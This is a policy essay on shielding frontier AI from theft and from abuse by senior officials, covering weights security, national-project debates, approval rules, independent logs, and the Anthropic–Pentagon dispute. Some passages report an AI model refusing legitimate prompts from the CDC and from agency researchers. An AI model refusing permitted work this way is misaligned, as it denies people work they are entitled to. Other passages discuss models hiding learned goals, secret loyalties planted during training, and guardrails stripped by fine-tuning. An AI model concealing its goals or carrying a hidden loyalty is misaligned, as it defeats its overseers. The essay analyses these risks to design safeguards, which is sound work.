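Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, argue that American AI companies are far too easy to steal from. The two work at Gladstone AI, which studies AI and national security. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists about how the United States might build superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than humans at every task, and concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American developers.

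One former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws. The first could give a user access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the second would have let any employee copy weights off the company's servers unnoticed. He said managers knew about the flaws and left them unaddressed for months. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed people like him, so readers can't check it. This evidence is a good reason to take theft seriously, but it doesn't prove that every company has lost its secrets.

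A thief who copies a model's weights immediately gains the benefit of the developer's initial training. The thief can also run the model outside the developer's monitoring, so a criminal group could ask it for help with a cyberattack without being detected that way. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that once AI can do AI research, stolen models could keep improving themselves or other systems. It also warns that governments may fail to recognise new threats if progress speeds up, which is a reason to tell officials more about models even while guarding the weights closely.

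Some of the most valuable secrets are ideas, so protecting the weights isn't enough. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could let a rival train a model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Harris and Harris therefore want to vet and monitor people as well as secure computers. Investigators would ask AI researchers in detail about their relatives and travel, monitor their communications continuously and inspect their personal phones and laptops. New research sites would be far from cities to make eavesdropping harder, and the NSA would help companies secure their networks.

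Harris and Harris consider the ordinary Top Secret clearance process too slow for vetting AI company staff, and say it ignores useful information, including much that is publicly available. They want a better process and an executive order that lets AI companies hire and dismiss staff based on the results.

Such strict vetting, they accept, would slow research and lose talent. A senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at leading developers were born abroad, and that many are Chinese nationals. They suggest expanding a scheme that lets national laboratories hire foreigners. They also say that Chinese intelligence pressures people of Chinese descent, including some American citizens, through relatives in China. But an investigator who treated Chinese descent as a warning sign would suspect a great many loyal people for every spy.

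The power to dismiss people on security grounds could also make it easier to remove critics. In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had written an internal memo criticising its security. The company's alleged reason was that he had leaked sensitive information. Another former researcher told Harris and Harris that AI companies were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. Harris and Harris want strong protection for whistleblowers, but under their proposed order a dismissed engineer could struggle to show that a security finding was a pretext. Dana Johnson had this difficulty when he sued Raytheon, because the court would not question the Navy's finding against him.

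### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that training artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret would make both loss of control and concentration of power more likely. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, thinks there is a good chance that a company will train AGI before 2030.

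Kokotajlo estimated that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first appears internally. He expects company leaders to keep AGI secret for longer, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competition and attempts to shut them down. He also expects them to be able to keep it secret, because AI can do much of the research and few employees need to know about it.

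He then predicts that the leaders will tell the White House, even if their motives are bad. A president who learned about the project from a whistleblower might close it, but one who had already approved it to stay ahead of China would probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor and could help discredit them. The president would also hesitate to consult outside experts, since each one might leak. A few dozen people would therefore be responsible for checking whether the AI was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to act on.

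Secrecy could lead to a loss of control because an AI system that has learned the wrong goals may try to hide this from its developers. Kokotajlo thinks openness would put between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower into looking for such faults. If the system does obey its developers, the small group in charge of it will have unprecedented power. He worries that even well-meaning people would be tempted to misuse that power. For example, they might ask the AI how to avoid prosecution for reckless decisions they had made earlier.

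Kokotajlo used to think openness was harmful because it would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race as hard as they could anyway, and that China would find out what American companies were doing even if the American public did not. He points to the Manhattan Project, whose managers hid the atomic bomb from nearly all of Congress but failed to hide it from Stalin.

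Harris and Harris want much more secrecy than Kokotajlo, but some of their evidence supports him. Everyone they spoke to agreed that a national project would use too much energy to hide, so China would know about it from the start. But knowing that a project exists is much less useful than having its weights or training methods. Kokotajlo's belief that secrecy fails against China is therefore plausible for information about what a model can do, but less so for information about how to build one.

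His proposals mostly respect this difference. A company would publish the best results from its internal systems, and its reasons for thinking those systems safe, once its models passed certain scores. It would let at least 10,000 outside researchers use every model it was still using internally, under heavy monitoring, while keeping the weights away from terrorists. It would also let employees criticise its safety arguments in public without checking their posts first. This last proposal is riskier, because someone explaining why a training method is unsafe could easily reveal the method.

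A reader who replied to Kokotajlo's essay doubts that openness would help. The reader argues that whoever sets the AI's goals has all the power, that the government will simply take over if a company goes public about its work, and that no existing process could give humanity as a whole a real say. People do need more than information to stop an abuse, but the reader underestimates how much institutions can do with information. The states that sued over the Treasury's payment systems, for example, could act because they knew what was happening. Publicity would come too late, however, if the small group had already used its AI to put itself beyond the reach of the courts.

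### Who should be able to use each capability

Kokotajlo focuses mainly on who knows about a capability. Forethought also considers who can use it, and compares the risk of a coup with the risk of proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to terrorists or hostile states. It considers four possibilities.

If the public has a capability, the opponents of a coup have it too, but so do terrorists. Forethought thinks the added danger is negligible for most capabilities, so developers can release them. If only one actor has a dangerous capability, terrorists may not get it, but nobody can match that actor. Forethought strongly advises against such exclusive access.

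Blocking everyone from using a dangerous capability is safe only if nobody can get around the safeguards. A chief executive who could switch them off would become the only user. Forethought therefore usually recommends sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted actors, such as auditors, government testing institutes and people from both the executive and the legislature, and having more than one of them monitor everyone's use.

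Forethought would share weapons research less than any other capability. Several government bodies should supervise it, and neither a private company nor a small group of officials should pursue it alone. Supervisors should also judge factories by what they could make, so a plant that builds civilian drones but could quickly and discreetly switch to armed ones needs close oversight. Under this arrangement, the supervising bodies can object to a weapon but have no comparable weapon of their own, so they depend on the kind of reporting that has often failed Congress.

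Forethought recommends giving cyber capabilities first to the people who secure AI companies and the armed forces, and to others once the most important systems are safe. Someone searching for flaws to repair could keep one secret for later use, so several people should oversee the search, and nobody should be the only person who knows about an important flaw. Forethought would exclude AI companies' executives and the staff who do the later stages of training from the first group, because they are best placed to give a model a secret loyalty. The executive order of June 2026 also gives defenders early access, but it doesn't exclude any senior official from the government's preview.

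A developer's employees and auditors should have access to AI models that can do AI research. If only the chief executive had the best research model, he could use it to give other AI systems a secret loyalty that nobody with a weaker model could find. This is the hardest of the four capabilities to share safely, because those employees know ideas that a spy could learn in ten minutes.

Forethought would share strategic advice most widely. A model that is very good at law, negotiation and political campaigning is useful to almost everyone, and a leader gains much less from it if the opposition has one too. Even if a public release would cause disruption, Forethought wants board members, auditors, representatives of all political parties and foreign governments to have access. A defence ministry would probably refuse to give foreign governments its best model for strategy. The argument for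 including opposition parties is stronger, because they would need good advice to resist an executive coup.

One model may have all four abilities. An opposition party can get the model's strategic advice without its hacking ability only if safeguards reliably separate the two, and Forethought accepts that developers can't yet make such safeguards robust against determined users. Developers could instead train separate models, but these may be less capable. Until one of these methods works well, a government that wants to restrict the most dangerous ability will tend to restrict the whole model, including the strategic advice that would be safest to share.

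*The coup that arrived early* argues that Forethought's proposals assume a gradual period in which companies and governments can agree on rules, but that Anthropic's Mythos model arrived before anyone had agreed on them. The early arrival makes the rules more urgent but doesn't change who should have access. It may also favour measures that a company can take alone, such as letting outside auditors use its internal models, over those that need a treaty or a new law.

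### A single national AI project

The dispute is sharpest over proposals to merge America's leading AI developers into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough note, examines how this would affect security, competition and the distribution of power. It says that anyone very confident that merging would be good should be less confident.

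A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and could have the best protection the government offers. If several companies have similar models, a thief needs to break into only one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each have an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so a merged project would be safer if its own chance of theft was below that.

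A merged project might still attract more serious attacks, and attract them before its defences were ready. A very large project would also have many staff and buildings to protect. Forethought therefore expects merging to do more to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has great resources and would have even more reason to steal them. The government could instead require or help several companies to meet a high security standard. Whether the government could do this well enough is one of the main uncertainties in the argument.

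Merging would also end the race between American developers, who may neglect safety to release models first. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single project, concedes that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. But competition sometimes improves safety, because companies look for faults in each other's models and want to appear responsible. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling computing power could increase America's lead, but it could also prompt China to merge its own developers.

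The main drawback of merging AI projects into one would be the loss of rivals with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. Nobody outside the project would understand its methods well enough to look for secret loyalties, and the AI systems inspectors used might themselves be disloyal. Forethought adds that several developers of similar ability could use their models to monitor one another, whereas if an army bought everything from one project, any hidden flaw would be present throughout its systems. A project without competitors would also have less reason to sell its best models to anyone else. Since there is only one president, a single project would probably be closer to the White House than any of several companies could be.

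Rival companies check each other better than they check the government. Anthropic quarrelled with the Pentagon over contract terms, but the Pentagon also made deals with eight other companies. Having several suppliers kept the armed forces from depending on one company, but it also meant that one company's refusal did little to restrain officials. A refusal restrains them only if most other companies with comparable models also refuse.

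Forethought thinks merging would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of the risk to democracy. That judgement depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many other estimates. Someone with a much higher estimate who also believed that a single project would be more careful could reasonably prefer to merge.

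People who take a national project seriously also recognize the danger of a coup. Harris and Harris write that an official appointed for four years could end up with more power than any leader in history. Yet they accept that, for security, the group in control "needs to remain small". They want checks in place before the technology arrives, including several independent approvals for major decisions. They would also let overseers speak directly to researchers, because some companies' policy teams filter what officials hear.

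Their model is the chain of command for nuclear weapons, but they acknowledge that an officer with a nuclear weapon decides little more than where to aim and whether to fire, while someone using a capable AI can ask for almost anything. They also admit that nobody has experience designing oversight for such a project.

Forethought would also have legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments oversee the project. It suggests letting several companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, so that the project would not control all use of its technology. But in a 2024 note, it asks what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring the rules. None of the proposals solves this problem convincingly. A president can ignore or amend a rule about a single project more easily than close several independent companies, so the rules would have to be much stronger to make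 up for the lack of rival projects.

### Whether secrets hold and trusted actors stay independent

Much of the disagreement depends on how the risks change as more people gain access. Let p be the chance that any one person with access leaks the model or the means to copy it within a year, and let w be the chance that such a person recognises a plot and reports it effectively. If n people have access and act independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and that of at least one effective report is 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ.

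The table uses p = 0.1% and w = 5%. In the last column, there is an 80% chance that the plotter controls everyone on the list, in which case nobody reports anything.

| People with access | Leak within a year | Plot reported, independent list | Plot reported, list probably controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 23% | 5% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 18% |
| 500 | 39% | almost 100% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 99% | almost 100% | 20% |

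The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why several trusted actors might be much better than one. Expanding access from 5 people to 50 makes a report four times as likely and adds less than five percentage points to the risk of a leak. Expanding it further to 5,000 adds very little protection and makes a leak almost certain.

This result depends on people being much more willing to report a plot than to leak a secret. Jack Teixeira's colleagues saw him misuse his access and mostly kept quiet, though he was junior to many of them. If w were only 0.5%, the chance that someone in a group of 50 would report a plot would fall to 22%. The agency would need about 500 people to get back to 92%, and would then face a 39% chance of a leak. Protecting people who report abuses can therefore do as much good as giving more people access, without adding to the risk of theft.

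The last column shows a bigger problem, which is that adding names to the list makes almost no difference if one official chooses everyone on it and can remove them. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos, is a real example of sharing with several trusted actors. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* names Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google and JPMorgan Chase among the partners, which received the model to defend important computer systems. These companies have their own money and technical staff, so it would be hard to mislead them about what the model can do.

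They are less independent in other ways. Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and both sell services to the government. None of the four companies has a duty to protect an opposition party, a court or a legislature. According to press reports, the administration later began deciding who could have early access to new models, which would give officials influence over the partners as well. A list like this protects well against criminals who attack banks, but less well against a president, who could drop a partner that objected.

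Past leaks give some idea of which secrets last. *The coup that arrived early* recounts that Anthropic accidentally revealed internal documents describing Mythos's dangerous capabilities, but a description is far less useful to a criminal than the model's weights. The Manhattan Project's managers hid their work from Congress far better than from Soviet spies. Such cases may exaggerate how often secrets get out, since nobody can count the ones that are still safe. Even so, they suggest that secrecy works better against a country's own legislators, who mostly rely on what officials tell them, than against a foreign state willing to steal.

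Tight access is therefore easiest to defend for weights and training methods. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, and a member of Congress can learn that a general is misusing a model without having a copy. Tight access is much harder to defend for information about what a model can do and which officials are using it, because overseers need that information and foreign spies may well get it anyway. Letting overseers use the model under monitoring carries more risk than giving them information, but much less than giving them the weights. The conflict between security and oversight is hardest to avoid with AI researchers, because the people best able to find a secret loyalty in a model need to know the training methods that a foreign state most wants to steal.

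## How controls could bind senior officials

Several trusted people with access to a model can restrain a general only if he can't choose or dismiss them. Nearly every control that researchers have proposed for senior officials depends on the same condition, because each puts a person or a piece of software between the official and the misuse, and a determined official will try to replace it.

### Approval by more than one person

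Under multi-party authorisation, a system carries out a sensitive action only after two or more people have approved it from their own accounts. An agency might require this for using a model without guardrails, switching off a log or starting a large training run. Forethought suggests that jobs using more computing power should need more approvals, because they are more likely to give an AI system a secret loyalty that nobody else can detect. It also suggests dividing control of autonomous weapons. Junior officers could each control a small group of them, so that a general would need human subordinates to use a large force. Alternatively, a large group could act only after several people had approved the order, and a court might be able to veto it.

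Suppose a general wants a model without guardrails for an improper purpose, and each approver would wrongly accept such a request one time in ten. Two approvers who judge independently would both accept it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But the general can try again with a better excuse. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Extra approvers also delay legitimate work. The last column of the table assumes that each approver wrongly refuses a proper request one time in twenty.

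| Approvers | One improper request passes | At least one of 50 passes | Proper request refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 99% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 39% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5% | 14% |
| Any number, all loyal to the general | 100% | 100% | never |

A third approver helps a great deal against a persistent general, but the three would block about one proper request in seven. Showing approvers every earlier refusal would be less disruptive, and it would make a repeated request look suspicious. Neither measure helps if the general can replace the approvers with loyalists. Even honest approvers may share a boss and the same career worries, so they will tend to make mistakes on the same requests. The true chance that two approvers both allow an improper request is therefore probably between 1% and 10%.

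At least one approver should be someone the general's department can't dismiss or promote. In the United States, Congress probably couldn't give that job to its own staff, because the Supreme Court has ruled that Congress may not control officials who carry out the law. Judges are a more realistic choice, since they already approve some surveillance.

### Verifying an order and vetoing it

The best-known two-person rule protects American nuclear weapons, but it doesn't restrain the President, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. The officers who receive the order check codes to confirm that it is genuine. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must then turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. These checks stop an impostor or a rogue officer from launching a missile, but the officers have no authority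 to veto a genuine order that they think is unwise.

Officers must refuse a plainly illegal order, but a launch crew has only minutes to decide and very little information. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

The Quebec Agreement of 1943 gave Britain a veto over the American bomb. Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent, and Britain gave its consent in July 1945. Forethought mentions the agreement as a possible model for sharing decisions about AI between countries. It is also a warning, because Britain gave up the veto in 1948 in return for promises of technical cooperation.

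An agency could easily adopt a two-person rule for AI like the weaker one used for nuclear weapons, under which two technicians would confirm that a request came from the defence secretary but could not veto it. To exercise a veto, they would need to know what he wants the model for, have time to ask questions, and be safe from dismissal if they refuse. Presidents have sole control of nuclear weapons largely because enemy missiles could arrive within half an hour. Few uses of AI are that urgent, though defending a network against an attack may be. In such cases an agency could let one person act alone, provided that the system alerted an outside body at once and the permission expired within hours.

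### Dividing up the work of building a model

Separation of duties is meant to stop anyone from putting a secret loyalty into a model, since approval rules do little about one that is already there. Different teams might prepare the training data, run the training and test the result, with no team able to alter another's work. More than one person would review all the code. Forethought wants human teams to keep control of separate stages even after AI can do all the work, because a chief executive could otherwise give the whole job to obedient AI systems.

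When training ends, the developer can calculate a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and store copies in several safe places. If the fingerprint later changes, someone has altered the model. A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the model had no secret loyalties to begin with, so Forethought also recommends alignment audits, in which specialists look for hidden objectives. It says auditors should have access to the model's internal workings, the training data and ideally the code, including its change history. A loyalty may depend on an unusual technique that is much easier to find in the data and code than in the finished model.

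A chief executive could defeat the separation by merging the teams or giving one person administrator rights over every stage. Forethought therefore wants security that holds against even the most senior insiders, and proposes that a designated team test it by trying to plant a loyalty under realistic conditions. The team should be free to pose as the chief executive, because staff who resist a stranger may still obey their boss.

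These measures slow research and give auditors knowledge that a rival would want to steal. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, Forethought would accept an internal audit team with full access and outside auditors with less, although the internal team would work for the executive it was supposed to check.

### Keeping logs outside the chain of command

With independent custody, the system sends each log entry immediately to a body that the agency head doesn't control, so the head can't delete the entry or choose who reads it.

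The Pentagon's arrangement for Anthropic's model Claude gave the supplier no such role. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Claude Gov, a version for national security users. A safeguard gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. If anyone reads them, it is presumably the government or the contractors that run the system.

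An inspector general could keep the logs, but presidents have dismissed inspectors general. An office that works for Congress would be safer from dismissal, though the executive might refuse to send it secrets. Encrypting the logs and splitting the key between two bodies would prevent either body from reading them alone. Whoever runs the system could still stop sending entries, so the custodian would have to treat a gap as a warning and be able to demand an explanation. The main risk is theft, because an archive of the government's most sensitive AI use would be extremely valuable to foreign spies.

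### Temporary and tiered access

Testers legitimately need models without guardrails, but rarely every day, so an agency could ban standing access. A tester would request the model for a named task, others would approve the request, and the permission would expire when the task ended. If 20 testers each needed the model for two five-day tests a year, this rule would cut the time in which they could misuse it from 7,300 person-days a year to 200.

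Forethought also suggests not training guardrail-free models at all. That would remove the most obvious danger, but anyone who can fine-tune a model may be able to strip out its guardrails, and researchers fine-tune models as part of their work. Forethought says preventing this needs more research. An official with a copy of the weights could have a technician strip out the guardrails, so the rule offers little protection if officials can get the weights.

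*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes tiers of access inside AI companies. Employees would get the access they needed for their work, and higher tiers might require a security clearance. An oversight board and a dedicated team would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the rules through technical monitoring and human review. Before using a new system internally, the company would describe the system's capabilities and safety measures to cleared staff and relevant government agencies.

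An agency could copy this arrangement, which would keep most staff away from the strongest models. But a top access tier, like a compartment, does little to restrain the people in it. It would restrain a chief executive only if the board could refuse him access, which is unlikely if he appoints the board.

### Models that refuse unlawful orders

Forethought recommends that developers train military AI to refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers can. It more tentatively suggests barring fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so human soldiers would have to deal with any insurrection. It also calls for autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on how well their training worked.

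A model's rules are hard to apply when people disagree about the law. The model could follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, but Forethought warns that the writers might have intentions nobody else could see in the text. Developers could instead train it to do what it predicts a committee would decide, but a committee that every military system obeyed could stage a coup itself. If the model interpreted the text alone, someone might find an unforeseen loophole. Forethought most firmly recommends testing models and their rules on an enormous range of cases, including absurd and controversial ones. This should help with legal disputes that people can imagine in advance, but it helps less when an official lies about the facts, because a model may be unable to check whether a court has really approved an arrest.

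Forethought also proposes configuring models to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. An alert could arrive within seconds, in time to act on even if the coup lasted only a day. But if a million users each had ten sessions a week, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 sessions would produce 100 false alarms a week, and each might reveal secrets to outsiders.

Anyone who can retrain the model can remove this control, and anyone who can buy another model can avoid it. The control also causes mistaken refusals, which could lead to deaths in a battle. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners corrected the problem.

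### Contract terms and the Anthropic dispute

A supplier can prohibit by contract uses that its model doesn't refuse. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The previous autumn, the Pentagon had asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

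Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also thought current models were too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic denied wanting any role in operational decisions.

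Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either of the things Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the limits. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that military authority and operational control belonged to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reports.

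The Pentagon has a serious argument that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and that a company with a veto over military operations would itself have a worrying amount of power. But two narrow restrictions, published and agreed in advance, give a company much less power than control over operations would. Allowing any "lawful" use may also be a weak limit. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post written with advice from a national security lawyer, argues that only the department's own policy specifically regulates autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite that policy.

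Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he threatened to either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its models without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger and the other its product as essential. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

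In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond. The entire official rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The Pentagon had also kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic right after declaring it a risk. Lin blocked the designation under one statute and the wider ban on contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers.

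On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute, FASCSA. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov once it was deployed. The majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority also concluded that the failed contract negotiations, not Anthropic's public criticism, had led to the designation. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion in the case under the first statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require malicious intent, while the dissenting judge did.

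The appeals ruling could discourage developers from training models to refuse unlawful orders. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. It also accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A department that disliked a safeguard could use the same reasoning to exclude the company that built it.

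On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

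Meanwhile, the department told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*). It is unclear whether this includes the NSA, which is part of the department. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency lost only some of its access to Mythos in June. In August, Vanguardia's *EU busca el dominio de la IA militar* reported that the NSA still had permission to use Anthropic's products despite the ban. Officials were testing whether Mythos could hack well-defended foreign networks, and a recently retired official compared stopping to unilateral disarmament.

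The contract was a weak control on senior officials even before the dispute. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the terms and could not directly see how the department used Claude. It might have learned of a violation only through a leak. The terms also did not cover much of what a plotter would do. The coup in Forethought's scenario, for example, involves neither mass surveillance nor autonomous warfare.

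Anthropic could also afford to refuse the Pentagon. Its agreement was worth up to $200 million, while its annualised revenue had reached $14 billion in February, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The day after the ban, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store. A smaller supplier that depended on defence contracts might have given in.

The company's resistance did make the demand public and force the government to defend its response in court. Forethought considers contracts one of the more practical ways to share power between companies and governments, and wants both sides to be able to veto particularly dangerous projects. A supplier would have a real veto only if it had technical means to enforce its terms and its competitors insisted on similar terms.

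### Protection for people who report abuses

When an official bypasses the other controls, an insider has to tell an outsider. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation as a last resort. For a classified system, reports must go to someone legally allowed to hear them, such as an inspector general or cleared committee staff.

The employee is vulnerable because a superior can have their clearance suspended, and courts seldom review the reasons. Under *Egan*, Congress could change this by letting a judge review any suspension that followed a report of abuse. A president might argue that such a law infringed his constitutional powers. The law would also help some employees who were mistaken or wanted to delay a justified dismissal, and each case would reveal secrets to more people. These drawbacks seem acceptable if only a few people could notice a plot.

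### Access for legislators and auditors

A committee that receives a report of misuse needs a way to check whether the report is true. Forethought proposes giving trusted outsiders the same level of access as the head of state and the AI developer's executives. Equal access has to include computing power, because an official who can run a thousand copies of a model has a large advantage over a committee that can run ten.

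In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, announced an agreement to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government. After Trump's order the following February, the GSA removed Anthropic from its AI platform and its government-wide contracts. Harris and Cho report that the GSA restored the company after Lin temporarily blocked the order. A legislature that gets its models through an executive agency could lose them in the same way. Congress would be more secure if it bought access itself and ran the models on computers the executive didn't control. This would cost money and create another target for spies. Members could also misuse the models for party politics, so Congress would need logs and reviewers too.

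### Safeguards for a single national project

Stix and colleagues expect many of the problems with internal use to remain if AI companies merge into a government project. Such a project would need tiers of access and separate teams even more than a company does, because it would have no rivals that could expose its failures. Forethought prefers a partnership with companies to outright nationalisation. It proposes dividing authority among the project's senior officials so that none could decide too much alone, and banning the use of the project's AI for any person's or party's political gain.

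The officials would be a weak check on the President if he appointed all of them. Congress could require some of the approvals to come from judges, and could keep copies of the model's fingerprint and logs outside the project. But Congress would have to write these requirements into the law that created the project, while the President still needed votes and money from Congress.

### If a leader removes the safeguards

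Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of these controls, but replies that some cannot be removed by any one person, including technically enforced contract terms and oversight by other parts of government. Other controls will be harder to abolish if they cause little delay and people understand why they exist. Forethought also thinks leaders might consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, so controls could prevent an attempt by removing that opportunity.

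The argument about opportunity is the most persuasive. A leader who must replace two approvers, cut off an outside log and find a new supplier has to take risks early, while opponents can still respond. Someone who would have drifted into abusing an unmonitored system might never take those steps. Forethought adds that even powerful people have reason to support controls now, before they know who will have the strongest AI.

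But having to remove a safeguard publicly deters a leader only if doing so has consequences for him, and recent experience is discouraging. Trump's unlawful dismissal of inspectors general stood, and officials who resisted DOGE's demands for access soon left their posts. None of this was part of a coup, and the public might react more strongly to an obvious threat. But a leader would probably describe the removal as a way to prevent leaks or cut waste.

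The claim that no single person can remove technically enforced terms is also untested in the most important case, because Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were not technically enforced. Even if they had been, the Pentagon could have switched suppliers.

In a secret programme, few people would know that someone had removed a safeguard. The system could automatically notify congressional committees and a court whenever someone disabled a log, changed an approver or installed a different model. The notice would not need to reveal what the model was doing. The system could also make new approvers wait 30 days before their approval counted, to give others time to respond before a leader could act. The leader could still order technicians to rewrite the software, but would need their cooperation, at least until AI could do that work.
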